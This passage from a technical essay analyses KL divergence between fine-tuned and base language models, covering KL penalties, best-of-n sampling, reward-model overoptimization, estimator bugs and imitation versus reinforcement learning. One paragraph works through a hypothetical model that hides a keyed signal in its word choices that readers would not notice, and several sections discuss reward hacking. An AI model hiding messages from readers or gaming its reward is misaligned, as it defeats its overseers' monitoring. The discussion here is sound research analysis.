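"Manner" here combines the last two lines of the formula. The policy that always gives the first response is more than three times as far away as the conditioned model, although both always give valid responses. A measure based only on validity would rate them equally natural.

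Real targets usually look more like the second row than the first. Neither manner term can be negative, so incidental changes in tone, length, format or vocabulary cannot reduce the distance. Demonstrations written by people or by another model contain many such changes. Only a target built by filtering the base model's own output avoids them all.

Suppose a policy always closes with "Does that answer your question?" If the base model uses this phrase in one out of 1,000 of the replies it ends with a question, the distance is at least 3.0 + 6.9 = 9.9 nats. It is exactly 9.9 if the target otherwise writes as the base model does when it uses the phrase. Defining the behaviour A more narrowly, as ending with that exact phrase, gives the same figure, because the phrase has a base probability of 1 in 20,000. Much of the gap between −ln P0(A) and the real distance may come from defining A too loosely.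 A developer who can identify what else the target's responses have in common can add it to the definition of A and get a better estimate before training.

The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* shows how arbitrary the extra distance can be. The network could name any digit of the right parity, so "4" was a correct answer to a picture of an 8. Its pretraining labels were chosen at random from the correct answers. One of the supervised training sets instead labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". If the network had learned in pretraining to spread its answers evenly over the five correct labels, matching this set would add ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the KL distance without making the network any more accurate.

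The split gives a rough idea of how much of the film-review model's 6.76 nats comes from making reviews positive. If at least one in ten of the original model's reviews was positive on every prompt, making all of them positive would have required at most 2.3 nats. The other 4.5 or so would have to come from changes in which positive reviews the model wrote, or in the negative reviews that remained.

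Reinforcement learning can also move a model far beyond the minimum divergence if nothing constrains it. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 only for meeting a requirement, it soon did so almost every time, but at a very large divergence from the original model. For the requirement "very positive", it produced strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". In a variant whose reward also favoured texts that were probable under the original GPT-2, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. The KL distance to a policy that always produces one sentence is that sentence's negative log-likelihood under the original GPT-2, so the probability of a single string is the right measure in this case, although it is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is.

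### Targets whose distance has a ceiling

By the chain rule, long responses have more places to diverge. For some targets the total nevertheless has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length. Suppose the base model is a mixture. With probability w it writes the whole response as the target policy π would, and otherwise it writes as some other policy ρ. Then

π0(y | x) = w × π(y | x) + (1 − w) × ρ(y | x) ≥ w × π(y | x),

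because the part that belongs to ρ can't be negative. No response is more than 1/w times as probable under the target as under the base model, so no log ratio exceeds −ln w, and neither does their average:

KL(π‖π0) ≤ −ln w.

If the target's weight in the base model is w = 0.001, its KL distance from the base model is at most 6.9 nats, however long its outputs are. Here w is the target's weight after the model has read the prompt, which may be much larger or smaller than its weight across all text.

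*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a mixture of components. These could be the sources of the training data, some polite and some toxic, and the paper sorts them into a well-behaved group and an ill-behaved one. It considers components that differ by at least a fixed amount per sentence. The KL divergence between two such components grows without limit as the text gets longer, but each component stays within −ln w of the mixture, where w is the component's weight.

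This works because the text is evidence of who is writing. Suppose a component has a weight of 0.001, and each sentence it generates is ten times as probable under that component as under the rest of the mixture. Its weight rises to 50% after three sentences and to 99.9% after six. From then on, the base model continues the text almost exactly as the component would, and further sentences add almost nothing to the distance. The distance to a rare character is therefore only a few nats, nearly all of which come from the first few sentences.

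Suppose a target hides a signal in its choice of words. Wherever two wordings are equally natural, a secret random key determines the preferred one, and the target uses it 90% of the time. The base model uses each wording half the time, so each choice adds 0.37 nats to the KL divergence. These contributions add up because the key is random and earlier choices don't help predict later ones. The KL divergence is 9.9 nats for a reply with 27 choices and 368 nats for a long document with 1,000. A reader might notice nothing odd about the text, but by this measure the target is much further from the base model than the rare character is.

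Experiments also show distances that grow with length. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the divergence from the data to the trained model rose in proportion to sequence length. They argue that an average log ratio poorly predicts what repeated sampling can find, and prefer coverage, a measure of the log ratio's tail. Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, because the rare character's divergence per token falls towards zero as the text gets longer, while the hidden signal's stays the same.

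### Is a real model such a mixture?

Treating a real language model as a mixture with a useful weight on the target is an assumption, since a network contains no list of characters with a probability next to each. Every model is trivially a mixture of its responses that show A and those that don't. The weight on the first group is then P0(A | x), and the ceiling is the −ln P0(A | x) of the conditioning identity. The assumption is substantive only when somebody names a particular policy, such as a doctor who stays patient through a long conversation, and claims that its weight is one in a thousand rather than one in a trillion. This is a strong claim because it requires the base model to give every possible response at least a thousandth of the probability that the doctor policy gives it.

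Wolf and colleagues give two reasons to take the picture seriously. First, training text comes from many sources, and a model learns the statistics of that text. Second, they found that the internal representations of Meta's LLaMA models cluster according to whether an input is a positive or negative example of a behaviour. However, the first reason concerns the data more than the network, and the clusters can't be used to determine a component's weight.

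The distance may have no ceiling if the network copies its sources imperfectly. Even a small average error of 0.01 nats per token in reproducing the doctor's way of writing adds up to 10 nats after 1,000 tokens, and the distance keeps growing. The network may be unable to copy some sources at all. For example, a small model can train on thousands of grandmasters' chess games and still play badly, and the distance to a target that plays like a grandmaster then grows with each move.

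If one can sample from a target, one can partly test the assumption by adding up the divergence position by position over longer and longer responses. A total that climbs past 6.9 nats rules out a weight of 0.001. If the total levels off, that fits the mixture picture's prediction but doesn't prove the picture right, because the fixed unlikely opening word gives the same curve.

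## What a KL penalty charges for a target

The usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With the base model as the reference, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Eπ[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π‖π0).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Eπ is an average over responses drawn from π. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how much reward each nat of divergence cancels. With β = 0.1, each nat cancels a tenth of a unit of reward.

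### The best policy under the penalty

Fix a prompt and divide the objective by β. Everything then fits inside one logarithm:

J(π) / β = −Eπ[ ln ( π(y | x) / (π0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ].

The bottom of that fraction is nearly a policy. It only fails to sum to one, so call its sum over all responses Z(x) and divide by it:

πβ(y | x) = π0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this back gives

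J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖πβ).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals πβ. So πβ is the single best policy. Its probabilities are the base model's, each multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

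Korbak and colleagues use the formula to explain why training should include the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because the objective doesn't reward variety. With the penalty, training becomes Bayesian updating, where the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and πβ is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then πβ is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

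On this view, the penalty is more than a safeguard because it helps define the target. Korbak and colleagues also point out that maximizing reward without a divergence term makes models degenerate, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimizes a divergence from a target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works well. They conclude that the divergence term accounts for the success.

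The Bayesian argument explains the form of the KL penalty better than its size. Halving β doubles the strength of the "evidence" without any new observations, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more cautiously calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings like β. But it does give base-model likelihood a definite role in training as the prior, which is low for an unnatural target.

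### The price in log-odds

Suppose every response that shows behaviour A earns a reward r and every other response earns nothing. The best policy then multiplies the odds of A by exp(r/β). Put in logarithms, the reward adds r/β to the log-odds:

ln [ q / (1 − q) ] = ln [ p / (1 − p) ] + r/β,

where p is the base model's rate P0(A | x) and q is the rate under the best policy. With r = 1 and β = 0.1 the reward adds 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

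| Behaviour | Base rate (invented) | Best policy's rate at β = 0.1 | Its divergence | β that gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a question | 5% | 99.9% | 3.0 nats | 0.19 |
| Some rarer behaviour | 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 6.4 nats | 0.11 |
| Rhymed couplets | 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1.6 nats | 0.073 |
| Some still rarer behaviour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.2 nats | 0.062 |
| The random string | 1 in 10^47 | 2 in 10^43 | almost 0 | 0.009 |

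A rare behaviour becomes common abruptly as r/β increases. Its probability reaches 50% when r/β is about −ln P0(A), which is the KL divergence of the closest policy that always shows the behaviour from the base model. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% takes an increase in r/β of only 4.4 nats.

The divergence column shows that measuring naturalness after training can mislead. Couplets are far less natural than questions, yet the best policy for couplets ends up closer to the base model because it mostly doesn't write couplets. A small divergence in a trained model may mean that the target was easy or that the reward was too small to outweigh the KL penalty, so one also has to check how often the model produces the target.

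The KL penalty applies to each prompt separately. Models V and W both answer in verse about 1% of the time, but V does so at the same rate on every prompt, while W does so on ten prompts in 1,000 and has one-in-a-billion odds of verse on the rest. At β = 0.1, the best policy starting from V writes verse 99.6% of the time, while the best policy starting from W still averages about 1%.

For the same reason, a given β produces different targets for different base models. Dymetman calculates that getting 90% valid answers with a reward of 1 takes a β of 0.23 if 10% of the base model's answers are valid, and 0.45 if half are. He suggests that developers choose the rate of valid answers they want, estimate the base model's rate from a batch of samples, and calculate β from the two.

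The table also assumes that the policy changes only how often A occurs. Any other change increases the penalty. The policy that closes every reply with "Does that answer your question?" was 9.9 nats from the base model. At β = 0.1, it receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.99, for a net score of 0.01. The untouched base model scores higher, at 0.05, because it asks a question 5% of the time and has no penalty. The policy closest to the base model that always ends with a question scores 0.70.

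A real network may be unable to represent the best policy, and training it with a weak KL penalty can then produce a narrow one. Dymetman tests this on strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A string is valid if its first and last tokens match, but the policy's last token can depend only on the middle one. Nine of the 27 strings are valid. At β = 0.1, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on a single string. He calls this collapse a failure because the same kind of policy can come much closer to the base model conditioned on validity. But his closest approximation by one measure produced valid strings only 39% of the time, and many developers would prefer the collapsed policy.

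*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes more of the collapse to the target itself. It argues that under common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards for all correct answers, the best policy already concentrates its probability. The formula makes this plausible, because if one correct solution is 1,000 times as likely as another under the base model and both earn the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio.

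### When the base probability is zero

If a response has a base probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise that probability. Multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero, and any policy that produced the response would have infinite divergence from the base model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about reference policies in general. Similarly, in Bayesian updating, the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

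A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so a target's probability can be very small but isn't normally zero, and the reward needed to reach it is finite. At β = 0.1, the random string needs a reward of 10.8 to reach 50%, while ending with a question needs 0.3. The formula describes the result of training only if the optimizer finds the best policy, so it leaves out the earlier problem that on-policy training would never sample the string.

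### The cost of picking the best of n

Developers can also get more reward without training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from the model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure is a policy, so it has a KL divergence from the model it samples.

The usual formula takes a short calculation. Let s be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. To be the winner, that response has to beat n − 1 others, so selection multiplies its probability by n × s^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is

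ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the base model, best-of-1,000 has 5.9 and best-of-60,000 has 10.0. When the number of samples is large, the divergence grows with its logarithm, so drawing ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 nats.

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. For example, if the reward is pass-or-fail and half the model's answers are correct, the KL divergence from picking a correct one is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

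With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policies under penalized reinforcement learning are exactly the ones that best-of-n produces. Both methods change how often A occurs but preserve the base model's relative probabilities among outputs in A and among outputs outside it. For a behaviour at 1 in 1,000, the best policy at β = 0.1 is the same as best-of-3,100. For one at 1 in a million, it is the same as best-of-22,000, which succeeds only 2% of the time. Finding one example of a behaviour takes about 1/P0(A) samples on average, and −ln P0(A), measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of that number.

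### What a budget of nats buys

Most rewards in practice are graded, and they often come from a reward model that only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early and influential attempt to measure how much improvement a given divergence yields in this setting, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimized GPT-3-type policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

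The gold score first rose and later fell, as the policies began to exploit the small models' mistakes. With d for the square root of the divergence, the curves followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000.

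Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that one shouldn't use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behavior substantially. The same objection applies to using a trained model's divergence to measure how natural its target is, because the divergence also includes anything else the training method changed.

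Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the score from the small reward model but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalized runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence but stopped sooner, much like runs that had been ended early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and it comes from 2022 work on GPT-3 models. Still, it is evidence against the idea that penalizing divergence from the reference steers a model towards the better of two equally distant policies.

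*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the useful divergence budget depends on the amount of preference data. The achievable gain grows as the square root of either the budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller.

Their model is a selection problem. Every possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction f of the responses suitable. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards. A better-informed policy sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and then picks a response. Its average gain over the base policy is at most

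σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2fM) } ).

The proof combines two limits:

- **Divergence.** A general inequality bounds how much an average can change between two distributions that are K nats apart. For bell-curve rewards and any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can expect only average reward from all the others. About 2fM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of that many bell-curve draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fM)) on average.

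Average reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of divergence because the bell curve has a thin tail. Restricting a policy to the best thousandth of responses takes 6.9 nats and raises the average reward by 3.4σ. Another 6.9 nats restricts it to the best millionth, but the average only rises to 4.9σ. This model could explain the square-root pattern, which Korbak and colleagues had listed among the things their Bayesian account couldn't yet explain. Leaving constants aside, doubling the gain takes four times as many nats, while the number of comparisons needed grows even faster, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

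Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each trained model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, either selecting responses by best-of-n or reweighting them with the exponential formula. For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

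This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square-root form. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square-root form fit clearly better for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, but its fit fell to about 95 or 96% with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, so their curves show what selecting from a fixed set of responses can achieve. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that actual reinforcement learning would use more divergence.

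The law estimates the KL divergence needed to improve quality, whereas the log-odds formula estimates the divergence needed to produce a specified behaviour. The law assumes that the base policy is no more likely to write good responses than bad ones. A capable base model often does better than that, so a given gain may require more or less divergence than the law implies. For naturalness, the law matters mainly, it seems, because it shows that the value of extra nats depends on how well the reward identifies the target. Past a certain divergence, a policy moves further from the base model without getting closer to what its developers wanted.

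### Which model the penalty measures from

In practice the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model, as mentioned earlier, and Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The penalty then measures how natural a target is for that model. Write πref for the reference. The two distances are related by

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖πref) + Eπ[ ln ( πref(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) ].

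The last term can be positive or negative. Instruction tuning will usually reduce the KL penalty for helpful answers. But suppose it also made couplets 100 times rarer, at 1 in 10 million. The KL divergence of a policy that always writes couplets would rise from 11.5 nats to 16.1, and at β = 0.1 the best policy would write them 0.2% of the time instead of 18%.

Some developers also update the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to give shorter answers and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, which keeps each update small without tying the model to its starting point. Each replacement resets the KL penalty to zero. If every round reaches its best policy, each one multiplies the target's odds by exp(r/β), adding r/β to the log-odds. At β = 0.1, couplets go from 18% after one round to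 99.98% after two. Even the random string would reach about 86% after eleven rounds, if every round somehow converged.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this arithmetic to compare resetting the reference with lowering β. If all i rounds converge, resetting leads to the same best policy as keeping the first reference and dividing β by i. In the experiments, lowering β on that schedule beat a fixed β, but resetting did better still. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately. So two runs with the same best policy in theory can produce different policies in practice, and the log-odds formula can't predict which will work better.

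### Weak penalties and no penalty

Lambert describes a penalty for diverging from a reference model as still standard in training on human preferences. For long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty as unnecessarily conservative. Without it, the objective does not penalize outputs for being improbable under the reference model. Every policy that always answers correctly gets the same maximum score, whether it is the base model conditioned on correctness or a single memorized solution. A policy trained this way may still stay close to its starting point, but because of the training method rather than the objective.

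Very weak penalties amount to nearly the same thing. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) used β = 0.005 in one set of experiments, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Taken at face value, this adds 200 nats to the log-odds of being correct, enough to make even the random string near-certain if it were the right answer. In those experiments the model learned from responses that older versions of itself had written. Training was unstable without the penalty, and two ways of adding it made training stable. A penalty this weak can therefore help to stabilize training, but it gives almost no information about which targets are natural.

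### Penalties that the code gets wrong

Even a stated β may not have the effect the objective implies, because training programs have to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Let u be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. The simplest estimator, K1, is −ln u. A popular alternative, K3, is u − 1 − ln u, which varies less and is never negative. Both give the correct divergence on average.

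Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which is how the divergence would change if each parameter changed. Part of that change comes from the estimate for a given response, and part from the policy sampling different responses. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in sampling, while adding it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes, accounts only for the change in the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that several open-source projects had added the estimate to the loss and generally got the wrong gradient.

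Shah and colleagues compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with fresh responses for each update.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a base-to-target penalty on each token | Stable, but less accurate |

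For K1, the first part of the gradient averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward loses nothing, while adding K1 to the loss contributes only noise. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on a maths test and 50.8% on college physics when trained with K1 in the reward, compared with 61.3% and 42.9% with K3 in the loss. Llama's gains were larger on maths than on other subjects. With either of the two stable methods, a lower β gave higher scores. A third estimator, K2, is half the square of ln u. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 gives the wrong value but the right gradient, the opposite of K1 in the loss.

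K3 in the loss matters most here because it is the usual form in GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. It replaces the target-to-base penalty with something close to its reverse. Take a behaviour that depends on a single token, with r = 1 and β = 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the best policy shows the behaviour 96% of the time if its base-model rate is 1 in 1,000, but only 2% of the time if that rate is 1 in a million. Under the reversed penalty, the figure is about 90% in both cases. Rarity hardly affects the reversed penalty, for the same reason that couplets barely affected the base-to-target divergence earlier.

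*What Broke & Why* (2026) found that nearly every GRPO implementation still used this form as of November 2026. It recommends moving the penalty into the reward until libraries adopt a corrected version, and reporting which estimator a run used and where it was applied. Without those details, readers can't tell from β how heavily a run penalized an unlikely behaviour.

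## How imitation and reinforcement learning pay for improbability

The log-odds formula gives the policy that penalized training should end at, but not how much training is needed to get there. That depends on both the training method and the base probability. A model with only two possible responses shows how much the required training can differ between methods.

### A model with two responses

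Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A or with something else, and training adjusts only the log-odds of A, z = ln [p / (1 − p)], where p is the current probability of A. A small increase in z raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model A every time and tries to increase ln p. The slope of ln p with respect to z is 1 − p, so gradient ascent moves the log-odds at the rate

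dz/dt = 1 − p.

Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 otherwise, and tries to increase the average reward, which is p itself. Its rate is

dz/dt = p(1 − p).

The extra factor of p appears because the model gets a reward only when it produces A, which happens in a share p of its samples. Each success moves z by the same amount as a demonstration would, and a failure doesn't move it. Most algorithms subtract the average reward first, so failures also move z, but its average rate of change stays the same.

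Integrating from the starting log-odds z0 up to p = 0.5 gives the training time:

imitation: 1 − z0 − exp(z0)
reinforcement learning: exp(−z0) − 2z0 − exp(z0).

For a rare behaviour, the first is about 1 − ln p and the second is about 1/p, where p is the starting probability. The last column below is for an idealized form of GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section.

| Starting probability | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | GRPO, idealized |
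|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ends with a question) | 3.9 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 (couplets) | 12.5 | 100,000 | 630 |
| 1 in 10^47 (the random string) | 109 | 10^47 | 6 × 10^23 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates. Lowering the target's initial probability from 1% to 0.01% less than doubles the training time for imitation but multiplies it by 93 for reinforcement learning.

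−ln P0(A) is the KL distance from the base model to the closest policy that always shows A. The time imitation takes is roughly proportional to this distance, while the time reinforcement learning takes grows exponentially with it. Another 2.3 nats adds about 2.3 units to the time for imitation and multiplies the time for reinforcement learning by ten. With the same base model, a target can therefore be moderately natural for imitation and practically out of reach for reinforcement learning.

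The figure of 109 for the random string is too high for imitation. A demonstration contains all ten tokens, and the model learns to predict each one from the correct tokens before it. If training could adjust the ten log-odds separately, they would all rise at once, and the whole string would reach 50% probability after about 27 units. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the complete string doesn't have this advantage.

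### How much depends on the algorithm

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximize different functions of the same success probability, p. REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method in the toy model, maximizes p itself. GRPO divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, and in the ideal case it maximizes the arcsine of √p, up to a constant. Under GRPO, the log-odds of success then move at the rate √(p(1 − p)), and training time grows like 2/√p for a small initial p.

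That ideal case assumes very large groups of samples. When groups have M responses and the success rate is far below 1/M, most groups contain no success, and Davis and Recht's formula reduces to the plain rate multiplied by √(M − 1). The number of units needed then grows like 1/p again. For couplets and groups of 64, it is about 12,600 instead of 630.

Another algorithm samples until it finds a success and then imitates it. Davis and Recht show that this is gradient ascent on ln p, so it needs no more updates than ordinary imitation. But each update takes 1/p samples on average. The total over training is exactly the same as for plain reinforcement learning with one sample per update, at 108 samples from a start of 1% and 10,000 from a start of 1 in 10,000.

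*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on image classification, a task that can be trained with either. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and the toy model predicts about 8 units for imitation and 1,000 for reinforcement learning. In the experiment, ordinary training on the correct labels improved steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from low starting success rates, even with very many samples per image. The paper's own method, which averages over successful samples only, closely tracked training on the labels when it had enough samples per image.

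That change can help a lot when successes are rare but not absent. On a maze task, the new method with 4 samples per maze outperformed a standard algorithm with 128. The researchers first trained the model briefly on demonstrations so that its success rate wouldn't start at zero. This takes little compute and avoids the need for about 1/p samples to get one success, where p is the model's initial chance of succeeding.

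### What the toy model leaves out

A real network shares its parameters across prompts. Rewarding couplets on prompts where they are already fairly common might make them more likely everywhere, in which case the estimate of 100,000 units is far too pessimistic. Training on other prompts could also make couplets less likely. The toy model can't represent either effect, and this is probably its most serious omission.

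It also holds the step size fixed. For a single prompt, the same policy maximizes p, ln p and the arcsine of √p, and a rule that takes bigger steps when gradients are small, as many optimizers roughly do, could remove much of the difference in speed. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any of the other functions to p, and expect the best choice to depend on context. However, no step size helps when a batch contains no successes. A run that draws 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of never producing a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

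When many prompts share one step size, the relative sizes of their updates matter more than the absolute sizes. Reinforcement learning's average update is 2,500 times as large on a prompt where p is 0.5 as on one where p is 0.0001, whereas imitation's is about twice as large on the second prompt. So even if an optimizer rescales every update, most of the change from reinforcement learning comes from prompts where the model already succeeds fairly often.

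### When ignoring improbable tokens helps

Supervised fine-tuning can also use a loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard loss, −ln p for each demonstrated token, with the simpler loss −p. The pull on the demonstrated token's score is 1 − p under the first and p(1 − p) under the second, the same two rates as in the toy model. The loss −p therefore treats improbable tokens much as reinforcement learning does, although the demonstrations still come from outside the model.

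They chose tasks with different degrees of support from pretraining, and used the average probability that the untrained model gave to the demonstrated tokens as a rough measure of that support. The puzzles ask the model to read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. One model from each domain shows the pattern:

| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Score before | Score with −ln p | Score with −p |
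|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

Across four models, training with the −p loss gave maths scores 4 to 16 points higher than training with the standard loss. In medicine, the two losses gave scores within two points of each other. On the puzzles, none of the four models produced an exact answer when trained with −p, though three of them also got only about 1% exactly right with the standard loss.

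The toy model predicts the puzzle result, since training with −p hardly moves a token whose probability starts near zero. The maths result needs a different explanation, because there −p did better despite being the slower loss. Li and colleagues also found that most of the standard loss's deficit in maths came from the least probable tenth of the tokens, and that training on only the most probable tenth beat standard training on all of them. Many improbable tokens in a worked solution may just be one writer's phrasing, and copying them harms a model that can already do the maths. If so, a low base probability means that a token takes more training to learn and may not be worth learning.

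Average token probability is therefore a useful guide to choosing a loss, but the evidence that it measures naturalness is weaker. The three domains also differ in other ways, including the length of the demonstrations and how the researchers scored the answers. Li and colleagues did vary model size within a fixed instruction-tuning task, and −p performed relatively better as the model grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also warn that predicted probability can differ from real capability, for example when a model is confidently wrong.

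### Using the base model's probabilities as weights

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) use the base model's probabilities in training. Before fine-tuning, they run the model once over the demonstrations and store each token's probability, which they call its prior support. In one version, they then multiply each token's standard loss by this probability. They treat a token's negative log-probability as a measure of how much the model must adapt to produce it, which is the conditioning identity from earlier applied to a single token.

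A method called DFT uses the same weights but recalculates them from the model as it trains, which amounts to using the loss −p. Wang and colleagues found that this creates a feedback loop. Tokens that started with high probabilities soon had probabilities near one, and the least probable fell towards zero. Fixed weights avoid the loop but slow the learning of rare tokens even more. In the toy model, learning with a weight fixed at 0.01 would take 558 units, compared with 5.6 for ordinary imitation and 108 for a weight that grows with p.

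A second version addresses part of this problem by using a token's rank as well as its probability. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one, keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least one half, and gives every kept token the same weight. The model's top choice is always kept, even when its probability is only 10%.

After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 maths solutions, Wang and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem:

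| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Standard loss | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| Weights from the stored probability | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| Selection by rank | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT made the model more accurate on average but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Computing the training weights from a reference model, the original model before fine-tuning, avoided that reduction. In a medical test, fine-tuning the reference on as few as 2,000 examples made its weights noticeably less useful. This is fairly direct evidence that the base model's probabilities contain information about what to train on, and that fine-tuning soon destroys some of it. Wang and colleagues leave tasks with weak prior support to future work, and the puzzle results suggest that weighting by probability would do badly on them.

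### The distance a target requires and the distance training travels

Besides taking time, training can move the model further from the base model than the target requires. The required distance is the smallest KL divergence from the base model among policies that meet the target, which is −ln P0(A) if the model must always show A. The travelled distance is the trained model's KL divergence from the base model. For the film-review model above, the travelled distance was 6.76 nats, while the required distance was probably no more than 2.3 nats.

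Imitation trains a model to match its demonstrations, including any incidental habits of style, even when they are improbable under the base model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so the model is less likely to pick up a foreign style.

Shenfeld and colleagues examined whether this difference explains why models forget less of what they already knew how to do when trained with reinforcement learning than with imitation. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and choosing the right software calls. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on Qwen, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL term. The maths demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry demonstrations from GPT-4o.

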